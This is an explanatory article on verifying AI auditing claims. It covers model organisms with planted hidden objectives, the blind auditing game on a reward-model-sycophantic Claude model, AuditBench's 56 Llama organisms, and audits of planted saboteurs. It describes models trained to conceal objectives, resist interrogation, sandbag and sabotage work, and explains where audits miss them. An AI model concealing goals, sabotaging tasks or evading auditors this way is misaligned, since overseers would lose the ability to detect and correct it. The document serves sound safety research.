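# Testing AI auditing claims on open training pipelines and models with planted behaviours

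## Auditing claims and the two ways to know the right answer

AI auditing means investigating a trained AI system to find out how it behaves and why. Most audits concern large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Such a network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network over trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Developers don't write the model's behaviour by hand, so they can release a model without knowing everything it has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in these systems.

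An *auditing claim* is a statement about what behaviour a model has, where the behaviour came from, or what the model lacks. For example, an auditor might report that a model flatters its users, that it learned to do so from a batch of old forum posts, or that a search for secret goals found nothing. With most commercial models, an outsider has no good way to check such a claim, because all the evidence came from the auditor's own tools. Checking it requires *ground truth*, a right answer that the tester knows independently of the tool being tested. Researchers can get ground truth in two ways. They can train a behaviour into a model themselves and see whether auditors find it, or they can take a model whose developer has published the whole training record and retrain it with part of the data changed.

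### Five kinds of claim

The plainest is a *behaviour claim*: the model has behaviour X. To verify it, a tester writes prompts that ought to bring X out and counts how often it appears. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, write the rate as

r(M) = E over x from D_trig of 1{M(x) is in Y(x)}

where M is the model, D_trig is the distribution of triggering prompts, Y(x) is the set of answers to prompt x that count as the behaviour, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the model's *expression rate*. A high rate is not enough by itself, since a model might give the same answer to everything. Wang and colleagues therefore take the trigger out of the prompts, measure again, and look for a low rate the second time.

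A *cause claim* attributes X to training data D. Suppose an auditor finds 3,000 fawning conversations in the training data of a model that flatters. This is suggestive, but the model might have flattered without them. Verifying the claim requires retraining the model without those conversations and checking whether the flattery goes away.

A *prediction claim* goes in the other direction, from data to a model that does not exist yet. It is a claim that training on D will produce X. To check it, the tester records the forecast, trains on D and then measures X. The tester also has to measure X before training, because the model may already show it.

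A *membership claim* holds that text T was in the training data. If the data are public, the tester can check the claim by searching them, without retraining, but must decide whether a near-copy or a translation counts. The result also depends on which data the developer published. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) distinguish the "pool" of source text they collected from the "mix" they trained on. Their pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion, so a search of the pool alone can find text that the model was never trained on.

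An *absence claim*, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, is the hardest to verify. Negative results can't prove it, because an untried prompt might still reveal an objective. But a tester can measure how reliable the audit is by running the same procedure on models with known hidden objectives and counting the misses, then on models without them and counting the false alarms. Even if the audit catches 20 planted objectives out of 20, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, and that bound applies only to objectives similar to those 20.

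### How training produces behaviour

Olmo 3 is a convenient example of how developers train a current model because Ettinger and colleagues documented every stage. In *pretraining*, the network first learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. In *midtraining*, it trains on 100 billion tokens that the developers picked to improve its coding, mathematics and general knowledge. It then trains on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant.

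Post-training turns it into one. In *supervised finetuning* (SFT) the model trains on example responses, and each update raises the probability of the response in the example. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

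Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. This makes auditing awkward, because what the model learns from DPO depends on the difference between the two responses, and neither need look strange when read alone.

*Reinforcement learning* is the last stage. The model writes its own answers, and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. Olmo 3 uses verifiable rewards (for example, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem), and Ettinger and colleagues extended the method to general chat. The published data for this stage are mainly prompts, but much of the text that shaped the model was its own output during the run.

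The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and step-by-step reasoning into the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training, so a habit of the finished assistant may have started before post-training.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at some step of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models acquire language, used checkpoints of the Pythia models from step 0 to step 143,000 and of Olmo 3's pretraining from step 0 to step 1,413,814. A *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation) is a way to finetune a model by training far fewer numbers than its weights contain. The researcher freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model runs on W + sBA, where s is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 8,192 by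 8,192 entries, an adapter of rank 64 trains about 1 million numbers instead of 67 million. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters to plant behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Planting a behaviour

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour so that they can study it. The planted behaviour serves as the answer key. Marks and colleagues ran the first blind auditing game in 2025, in which auditing teams had to find an objective that other researchers had planted. Scoring is simple in principle because the tester compares the auditor's answer with the training goal.

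But the tester knows only what the training was meant to do, and training can have other effects too. Wang and colleagues compare two model organisms that both show their planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One answers ordinary chat messages normally while the other breaks down into repeating itself, a difference that the expression rate doesn't measure.

The larger worry is that a planted behaviour may not resemble one that arose from ordinary training. Wang and colleagues point out that tests on model organisms assume the organisms represent deployed models well enough for the results to carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues found a clear case where they did not. Their models often confessed the hidden behaviour when asked directly, which the researchers considered unrealistic for a capable model hiding something, so they had to add a further round of training against confession. Planted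 models are the best available source of known answers for checking claims about behaviour, but a tool's score on them is evidence about natural behaviours only to the extent that planted and natural behaviours are alike.

### Retraining without the suspected data

The *retraining test* deals with behaviours that nobody planted. Let D be the training data, S the suspected subset, A the training procedure (which takes in data and returns a model), and b the behaviour measure, usually an expression rate. Then

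effect of S = E[b(A(D))] − E[b(A(D without S))]

A positive effect means that S raised the behaviour. The E is an average over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and data order, which vary with the random seed. Two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, so one run with S and one without may differ by chance.

In a made-up case, a model flatters on 12% of test prompts when trained with S and on 3% when trained without it, a difference of nine points. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ of four points, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n) for n runs with S and n without. That is 5.7 points with one run of each kind, which leaves the result in doubt, and 2 points with eight of each.

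The formula can also miss causes when the data are redundant. Suppose two separate collections of documents are each enough to teach the model to flatter. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the formula gives both an effect of zero, even though removing them together would end the flattery. A zero therefore means that the model did not need S, given the rest of the data, not that S was harmless. Removing S also shortens the training run, which might change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the content of S, so a careful tester replaces S with neutral text of the same length.

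The formula does not specify which S to try. With 6 trillion tokens on record, there are far too many possible subsets to test them all, and having the data does not reveal which part of it mattered. Methods of *training-data attribution* try to narrow the search by scoring training examples for how much they contributed to a behaviour. These scores are in effect guesses at the outcome of retraining, so they need to be tested by retraining just as much as an auditor's hunch does. A tester can use a public record to settle membership claims and, with retraining, cause claims. But the record does not list the model's behaviours, so the tester still needs planted behaviours to measure how many an audit missed. Prediction claims can be tested with either a public record or planted behaviours, since the tester trains the model in any case.

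### What auditors look at inside a model

A *black-box tool* uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A *white-box tool* reads or changes the model's weights or its *activations*, which are the numbers each layer computes as it processes a token. Six terms, including activations, cover most of the white-box work that auditors have tested.

The *logit lens* takes activations from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. The output is a list of the tokens that score highest partway through the computation.

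A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

A researcher makes a *steering vector* by subtracting a model's activations on one set of prompts from its activations on a contrasting set, such as dishonest answers from honest ones. Adding that vector to the activations while the model writes pushes its output toward the second set, in this case toward honesty.

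A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of a small OLMo model, which was possible only because Ai2 saved and published them.

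An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Sheshadri and colleagues queried theirs five times at every token position.

### Open weights and fully open models

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the developer publishes. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examined this question for research in general in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, and their answer also applies to audits. They define a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input and get the whole probability distribution.

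On a closed model, a researcher can show that the system did something at least once, but firmer conclusions are harder to support for two reasons. First, the provider may change the model without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Second, the behaviour may come from a hidden system prompt, a filter or a search tool instead of the language model. Open weights remove both problems because the researcher can run a fixed copy of the model without these additions. They also give the researcher access to the activations.

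Open weights are not enough to explain where a behaviour came from. According to the checklist by Michaelov and colleagues, claims about why a model responds as it does, or that a design feature affects its behaviour, require enough information about the model's design, including its training data, to rule out confounds, meaning other factors that would produce the same result. They add that questions about the role of data often require some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients, and that several training runs with different seeds support stronger inferences. Ettinger and colleagues describe such a confound. Researchers had been testing reinforcement learning on open-weight models with undisclosed midtraining data. If those data contained the test questions, even meaningless rewards could appear to work as well as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues removed the overlap between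 the reinforcement learning data and the earlier stages for their own experiments, which they could do only because they had all the data.

Complete openness lets others run the experiment needed to test whether an association is causal. Openness alone does not establish causation, as Michaelov and colleagues state explicitly.

Researchers use "open" to mean different things. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that well-known families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama come with public weights and enough detail to run them, while Pythia and OLMo also come with a public training record. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement reserves "fully open" for models with public training data, code and weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss family of models, also asks for open recipes and "open values", and includes the charter that guided alignment training. Intermediate checkpoints matter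 as much as any of these for retraining tests, so a *fully open model* here means one with public weights, data, code, recipes and checkpoints.

Several 2026 releases come close to that or meet it. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small models in the spirit of Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on a standard knowledge exam. In March, Ai2 had released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a mixed architecture. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model trained on AMD hardware, with checkpoints for everything from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Other releases have gaps. OpenEuroLLM promises a model "fully open, end to end" in its *Prelude 9B* announcement, but a footnote adds that the data for annealing, the final phase of training the base model, are still to come. Until then, a search of the Prelude data could miss text the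 model saw. In *K2 Horizon*, Cornelißen (2026) found that the training data promised for that family of six models were still missing the day after its release.

| Family | Newest release | Parameters | Public data | Public checkpoints | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | up to 12B | Pretraining data, in training order | Steps 0 to 143,000 | *Puro-2B* |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7B, 32B | Mixes and pools for base training; SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning sets | Intermediate and final, every stage | Ettinger and colleagues |
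| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275M to 2.7B | All three stages of base training | 1,707 | Ai2 |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | 8B, 70B | List of all training sets; SFT mix; preference pairs | Major intermediate ones, and one for each main post-training stage | Xu and colleagues |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 16B, of which 2.8B active per token | Data mixtures | Every major stage | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
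| Prelude | December 2026 | 9B | All but the annealing phase | Intermediate, before and after annealing | OpenEuroLLM |

Outsiders have already used such records. Ai2 credits independent researchers with finding unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge through its open releases. Repeating the training is expensive, however. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at market rates. The eight runs a side from the example above would cost around $44 million. Post-training took only about nine of the 56 days, so a tester who suspects something in the post-training data can start from the published base model and avoid most of the expense. For suspicions about pretraining, the affordable option is a small model. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro, which has 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one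 machine with eight GPUs, so the same sixteen runs would take a little over two weeks. This works only if a model that small shows the behaviour.

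## Blind audits of models with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the first blind auditing game. A red team trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. Four blue teams, who knew nothing about its training, then tried to work out what was wrong with it. Later researchers have reused this model and copied the game's format, so a good deal of the evidence on auditing tools depends on how the red team built the model.

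### How the red team planted the objective

The planted objective concerns reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is a second network trained to imitate human judgements, so people don't have to score each answer. If it makes systematic errors, the model in training can earn reward by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even where users would not want it. They called this reward-model sycophancy.

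The red team first invented 52 errors, or "biases", in reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote paper abstracts, company memos, webinar transcripts and other documents that treated the biases as fact and attributed their discovery to a fictional Oxford study. The red team continued Haiku's pretraining on these documents. After this step, the model could describe the biases, but it exploited them about as rarely as ordinary Haiku did.

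The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other 5. They first used supervised finetuning on answers that exploited the 47, leaving out any conversation in which one of the 5 could have applied. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that rewarded exploiting the 47 and neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the 5.

The resulting model sometimes admitted its objective when asked to explain its behaviour, which would have made the audit too easy. The red team therefore made concealment one of the 47 biases by stating in the documents that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge the influence of RLHF flaws. They also added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning so that the model learned to resist it.

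### Why five biases stayed out of training

Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. A model that puts chocolate in recipes after training on chocolate recipes might only have learned a habit, and 47 trained behaviours could be 47 separate habits. The held-out biases can help distinguish an objective from a set of habits, because finetuning never rewarded them and their only link to the other 47 is that the documents attribute all of them to reward models. The red team measured how often the model expressed each bias, counting only responses in which the bias could apply. This rate rose during finetuning for the held-out biases as well as the trained ones.

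In a second check, they gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a fondness for needless code blocks. They then asked about a different article and looked for the bias in the answer. A merely suggestible model might pass this check, so they repeated it with biases attributed to mathematicians, academic reviewers and other parties, and subtracted those results from the original ones. The difference was near zero before finetuning and grew during it. A model trained without the synthetic documents showed much less of the behaviour on both checks, so the generalisation depended on the information in those documents.

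This is good evidence that the model has an objective in the researchers' sense, which concerns how behaviour generalises and does not require the model to represent the objective internally. It also matters for grading, because an auditor who lists 52 odd behaviours and attributes them all to one objective is making a claim beyond the behaviours themselves. The red team could mark that claim right or wrong only because they had checked that the model had the objective.

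### The game

The blue teams first had about a day to look for anything concerning. In the second part, planned to last two days, the red team would point out that the model tended to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and ask the blue teams to find the cause and any related behaviours. This tendency was one of the held-out biases, so the finetuning data contained no demonstrations of it. A report passed if it explained that the behaviour came from exploiting reward-model biases and named more than 90% of those biases.

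Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 450 (0.01%) of them from the synthetic documents. It also included all of the roughly 70,000 finetuning examples and about 10,000 high-scoring episodes from reinforcement learning, without the hostile questioning. The organisers asked Team 3 not to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model through an API. The times below are how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional biases. After that, the full list was easy to get by searching the data or asking the model.

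| Team | Access | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | An SAE feature |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | SAE features and prefilled answers |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Prefilled answers and keyword search |
| 4 | API only | 14+ | 70+ | Did not find the objective |

Team 1's success was the work of one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the most active SAE features, interpreting each by the training text that activates it most. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was activated most by the synthetic documents. Team 1's time of 90 minutes probably overstates the method's speed, because the organisers formed the team after the fact. There was originally a single SAE team,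 and this researcher, who was in New York, solved the game before most of the Californian members were awake. The organisers then made the remaining members Team 2 so that they could keep playing.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and noted its odd behaviour. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly switched to one of its trained behaviours, then inspected similar features. One of these led them to 44 finetuning examples in which the red team had failed to delete the model's private planning notes. Team 2 used the format of those notes for *prefill attacks*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Finally, they wrote a single prompt listing the behaviours they had found, and the eighth most active feature on it was about reward-model biases.

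Team 3 had the model's weights but used it only as a black box. They prefilled a fake hidden scratchpad with the start of a sentence about what the model should remember not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations, which repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before they could search the data for those terms, they found one of the synthetic documents by luck. They had searched for "Carlos Mendoza", a name from a reinforcement learning example, and the synthetic documents reuse the same few invented names. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

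Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the model's behaviours and never found their cause. The team could not rule out that someone had trained each behaviour directly. Teams with access to the training data could often rule this out by checking it.

### Which access the successes depended on

All three winning teams used the training data, where they found the synthetic documents. The case for using model internals is weaker, because Team 3 won without them and Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 could have too. They used a small open-source model to rank texts by how similar in meaning they were to Team 1's sentence, and a synthetic document came 20th. This semantic search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success is poor evidence that SAEs can extract knowledge a model conceals.

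SAEs did better from other starting points. Searching the data with a transcript of an oddly chocolatey recipe returns recipes, but the SAE features active on such a transcript included one about reward-model biases. Two features about these biases were also active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. However, the researchers who found this already knew the planted objective, and their SAE had trained on text that included the planted documents. A blind auditor might not have picked the same features, and an SAE trained on other data might not have had them.

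A team could in principle have won without the data, because the model would list all 52 biases when asked directly about the Oxford study, but Team 4 never learned that the study existed. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, which exposed the biases in 1.2% of transcripts, and complete third-person descriptions of the assistant, which exposed them in 11.4%.

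The game can't show how much access to the training data helped, because Team 4 differed from the others in several ways. It had no access to the model's weights, came from outside the company and got only one day for the second part. The data were also unusually helpful because they stated the hidden objective outright, which Marks and colleagues consider unrealistic. An objective that arose from ordinary training may not be stated in any document, so a search of the data could miss it.

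### An open copy of the model

Outsiders could not repeat any of this, because Anthropic does not release Haiku's weights. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a version built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the finetuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt they sampled six answers, counted the biases each one exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They then taught the model to conceal its objective with another round of DPO on transcripts of automated interrogations.

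The model's exploitation of held-out biases rose with DPO but fell below its pre-finetuning level with supervised finetuning on the high-scoring answers. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some conversations in which a held-out bias could have applied. Supervised finetuning on those conversations would have taught the model not to apply the bias, whereas DPO learns from the contrast between two answers that both leave it out.

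The Llama copy is also a weaker example of a model with an objective. On the test with new biases in news articles, Haiku's preference for exploiting reward models over other parties grew by 11 percentage points during training. Llama's grew only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. A tool that finds the cause of the Llama model's behaviour may therefore be finding a set of loosely related habits rather than a single objective.

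But it conceals the objective better. After the last round of training, automated interrogators almost never got a confession, even when they could prefill answers or already knew the secret. The two techniques that had exposed Haiku in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples failed almost completely. Marks and colleagues had cut Haiku's concealment training short for technical reasons, which may partly explain why black-box methods succeeded on it.

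White-box methods looked more promising on the copy. Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE made for the ordinary Llama model, which had never seen the planted documents, and found a feature that is active where the copy exploits a bias, for instance when it recommends a film or inserts a country's population. In the ordinary model, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor who saw it active during a film recommendation might not think of reward models, and no one tested this in a blind game.

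Researchers have since used the copy to test new tools. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a LoRA adapter containing an "honest persona" that reviews the model's last answer. The adapter is off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer. Their best version flagged 96.6% of responses that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean ones. Without the adapter, the model flagged none of its own bad responses. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the same responses, so nearly half could be flagged without any knowledge of the biases.

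Half of the responses in this test exploited a bias, a far higher share than in normal use. If only one response in 100 did, and the persona's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about five out of six flags would be false alarms. The persona also had a much easier job than a blue team, since it judged one response at a time and did not have to discover what was wrong with the model as a whole. A test on a single model also can't show how a tool handles other behaviours, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues later built the 56 models of *AuditBench*.

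### Replacing the auditors with agents

Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this to test three automated auditors, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The first is an investigator agent that chats with the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. On the Haiku model from the blind game, it found the answer 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

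Repetition alone could account for a gain of that size. If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, the chance of at least one success in four runs is 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%. The combining agent would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to read the many transcripts it flagged. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the ten test models got their behaviours from instructions in a system prompt. Nothing was planted in their weights, so these results measure how well an agent draws out a behaviour and can't be compared directly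 with the result on the Haiku model. VentureBeat adds that the agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with some that are hard to trigger.

Because the agents can repeat an audit, researchers can take away a tool and see how much the success rate drops. The Anthropic team found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning the game. But they had used the game while developing the investigator, so its success rates there may be higher than on an unfamiliar model.

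A newer tool reduces the dependence on training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. On the same Haiku model, agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with baseline tools. Some succeeded even though neither they nor the autoencoder had seen the data that planted the objective. At least on this model, then, access to internals can make up for missing data. The descriptions contain false details (one might name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty), so the researchers read them for recurring themes.

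### Telling saboteurs from benign models

A game with only one model, which has a planted behaviour, can't measure false alarms, so other games have included benign models. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the blue team had 40 person-hours to tell three benign models from two that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applied the idea to the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They made five models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of the company. Three were saboteurs, trained to undermine Anthropic's work, and two were benign. To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage tasks, recorded the results, deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and finetuned on what remained.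 Two saboteurs learned from a model told to be subtle, and one of those was also trained on synthetic documents that gave it a motive. The third learned from a model told to do as much damage as possible.

An automated agent called Petri then tested all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the output and classify the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

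Petri alone would have caught one of the three saboteurs. Its summary report and average scores clearly singled out the one trained for maximum damage, but the other two looked much like the benign models. Their transcripts contained evidence against them, including some explicit statements of intent to sabotage. Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged this evidence, but it was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

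An average can hide this. Suppose an agent scores 2,000 transcripts per model for misbehaviour, and ordinary transcripts average 2 points with a standard deviation of 2. If a model's sabotage is visible in 1% of its transcripts, and each of those scores 9, its average rises by only 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is 2√(2/2,000), or about 0.06 points, so the rise could easily be chance. But someone who reads the 50 highest-scoring transcripts will probably find several of the 20 that show sabotage. Bowman found many of the incriminating transcripts in much this way, by sorting on a score for bizarre behaviour.

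The benign models made the averages even less useful because they misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do. One gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor. In this respect the test was harder than a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

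In other respects the audit was easier. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, and all of them sometimes committed sabotage too blatant to pass for a mistake. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to detect it. Some of the confessions came from prefill attacks and from reading the models' scratchpads, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that these methods may work only on models with planted behaviour. They expect a model whose sabotage always looks like honest error to be much harder to catch, because an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. With only three saboteurs, even a perfect score leaves a 95% upper confidence bound of 63% on the miss rate.

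Treutlein and colleagues did not test a sabotaging model that can recognise an audit and behaves well until it ends. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) studies active deception using an automated red-team agent, which writes and revises prompts to make a model fool a particular auditing method.

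## AuditBench: comparing tools across 56 models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a set of 56 model organisms that Sheshadri and colleagues built to compare auditing tools. It covers 14 behaviours. For each, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. The results below come from the newest version of the paper, which has three more authors than the March 2026 announcement and somewhat different numbers.

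### How the researchers made the models

All 56 models play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a made-up company. To plant a behaviour by *transcript distillation*, the researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet to act as PRISM-4 with that behaviour, recorded its conversations and finetuned Llama on them. They used 6,000 transcripts for each behaviour. Half came from scenarios written around the behaviour, including borderline ones where it should not appear. The other half were ordinary conversations, which kept the model's other behaviour normal.

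*Synthetic document finetuning* plants a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 invented a story in which researchers discover it in PRISM-4, and a smaller Claude model expanded the story into 40,000 documents. Llama learned how PRISM-4 behaves from these documents, and it behaves that way when a system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

To teach concealment, the researchers had an automated interrogator extract confessions from a Claude model playing PRISM-4. Another model rewrote the confessions so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. The researchers then trained half of the Llama models on the rewritten answers with supervised finetuning (SFT). They trained the other half with *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, whereas DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. The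 rewritten answers were labelled good and the original confessions bad. Both groups were also trained on 1,000 transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, to keep it from fading. Even the models planted with documents were therefore trained on some demonstrations, so the two planting methods partly overlap.

AuditBench tested each model on 50 scenarios to check that it had learned its planted behaviour. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did. But the test included only scenarios in which the behaviour should appear, so a model that showed it everywhere would also have passed.

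In March, Sheshadri and colleagues also reported how often the models confessed. Before the concealment training, models planted with transcripts confessed on about 9% of held-out prompts, and models planted with documents on about 51%. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. The researchers later found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly trained the model to produce a user's message instead of an assistant's answer. Many KTO models had therefore learned to finish an answer and then write the user's reply. On prompts chosen partly to provoke this, the worst model did it in 66.3% of responses. After the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, that model's rate fell to 0.6%. The retraining probably explains part of the difference between the March results and the current ones, in which KTO still produces fewer confessions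 than SFT.

The researchers also released a set of models with the same behaviours, built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, but their main results all come from Llama.

### A single audit

The auditor is an investigator agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions are to find the behaviour planted in PRISM-4. It can always write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations. In most runs it gets one extra tool.

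One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An agent could audit it with *scaffolded user sampling* as the extra tool. In plain user sampling, the agent makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. In the scaffolded version, a second language model first writes 20 or 100 different starting points, and the tool returns everything the audited model writes from them. If some of the invented users say they work at Anthropic, the agent can ask for feedback as an Anthropic researcher and then as someone from another lab, and see the difference. It then writes down the suspected trigger, the behaviour, quotations as evidence, and similar prompts that did not set the behaviour off.

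The agent continues until it has generated 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, even if it is sure of its answer. It then cuts its list to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, compares these with the true description and passes the run if any of them captures the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of the 56 models and 13 set-ups (chat alone and 12 added tools), for a total of 11,648.

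### What ten guesses do to the score

Wrong guesses are not penalised, so the agent benefits from covering many possibilities. If each of ten guesses independently had a 4% chance of being right, the agent would pass 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34% of the time, close to its actual score of 35.5% with chat alone.

An agent might also get some answers right without contacting the model. Several of the 14 behaviours are familiar worries about AI systems, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations and hardcoding the answers to coding tests. If an agent listed ten such worries and they covered three of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21%. The judge's instructions to reject vague guesses would not prevent this, because a familiar worry can be specific. Sheshadri and colleagues report no baseline for an agent without access to the model, so it is unclear how much of the 35.5% came from talking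 to the model.

This matters less for comparing tools, since every tool gets the same ten guesses, than for reading a score as the chance that an audit would succeed. An auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find. AuditBench also has no benign models, so it can't measure false alarms.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
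| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

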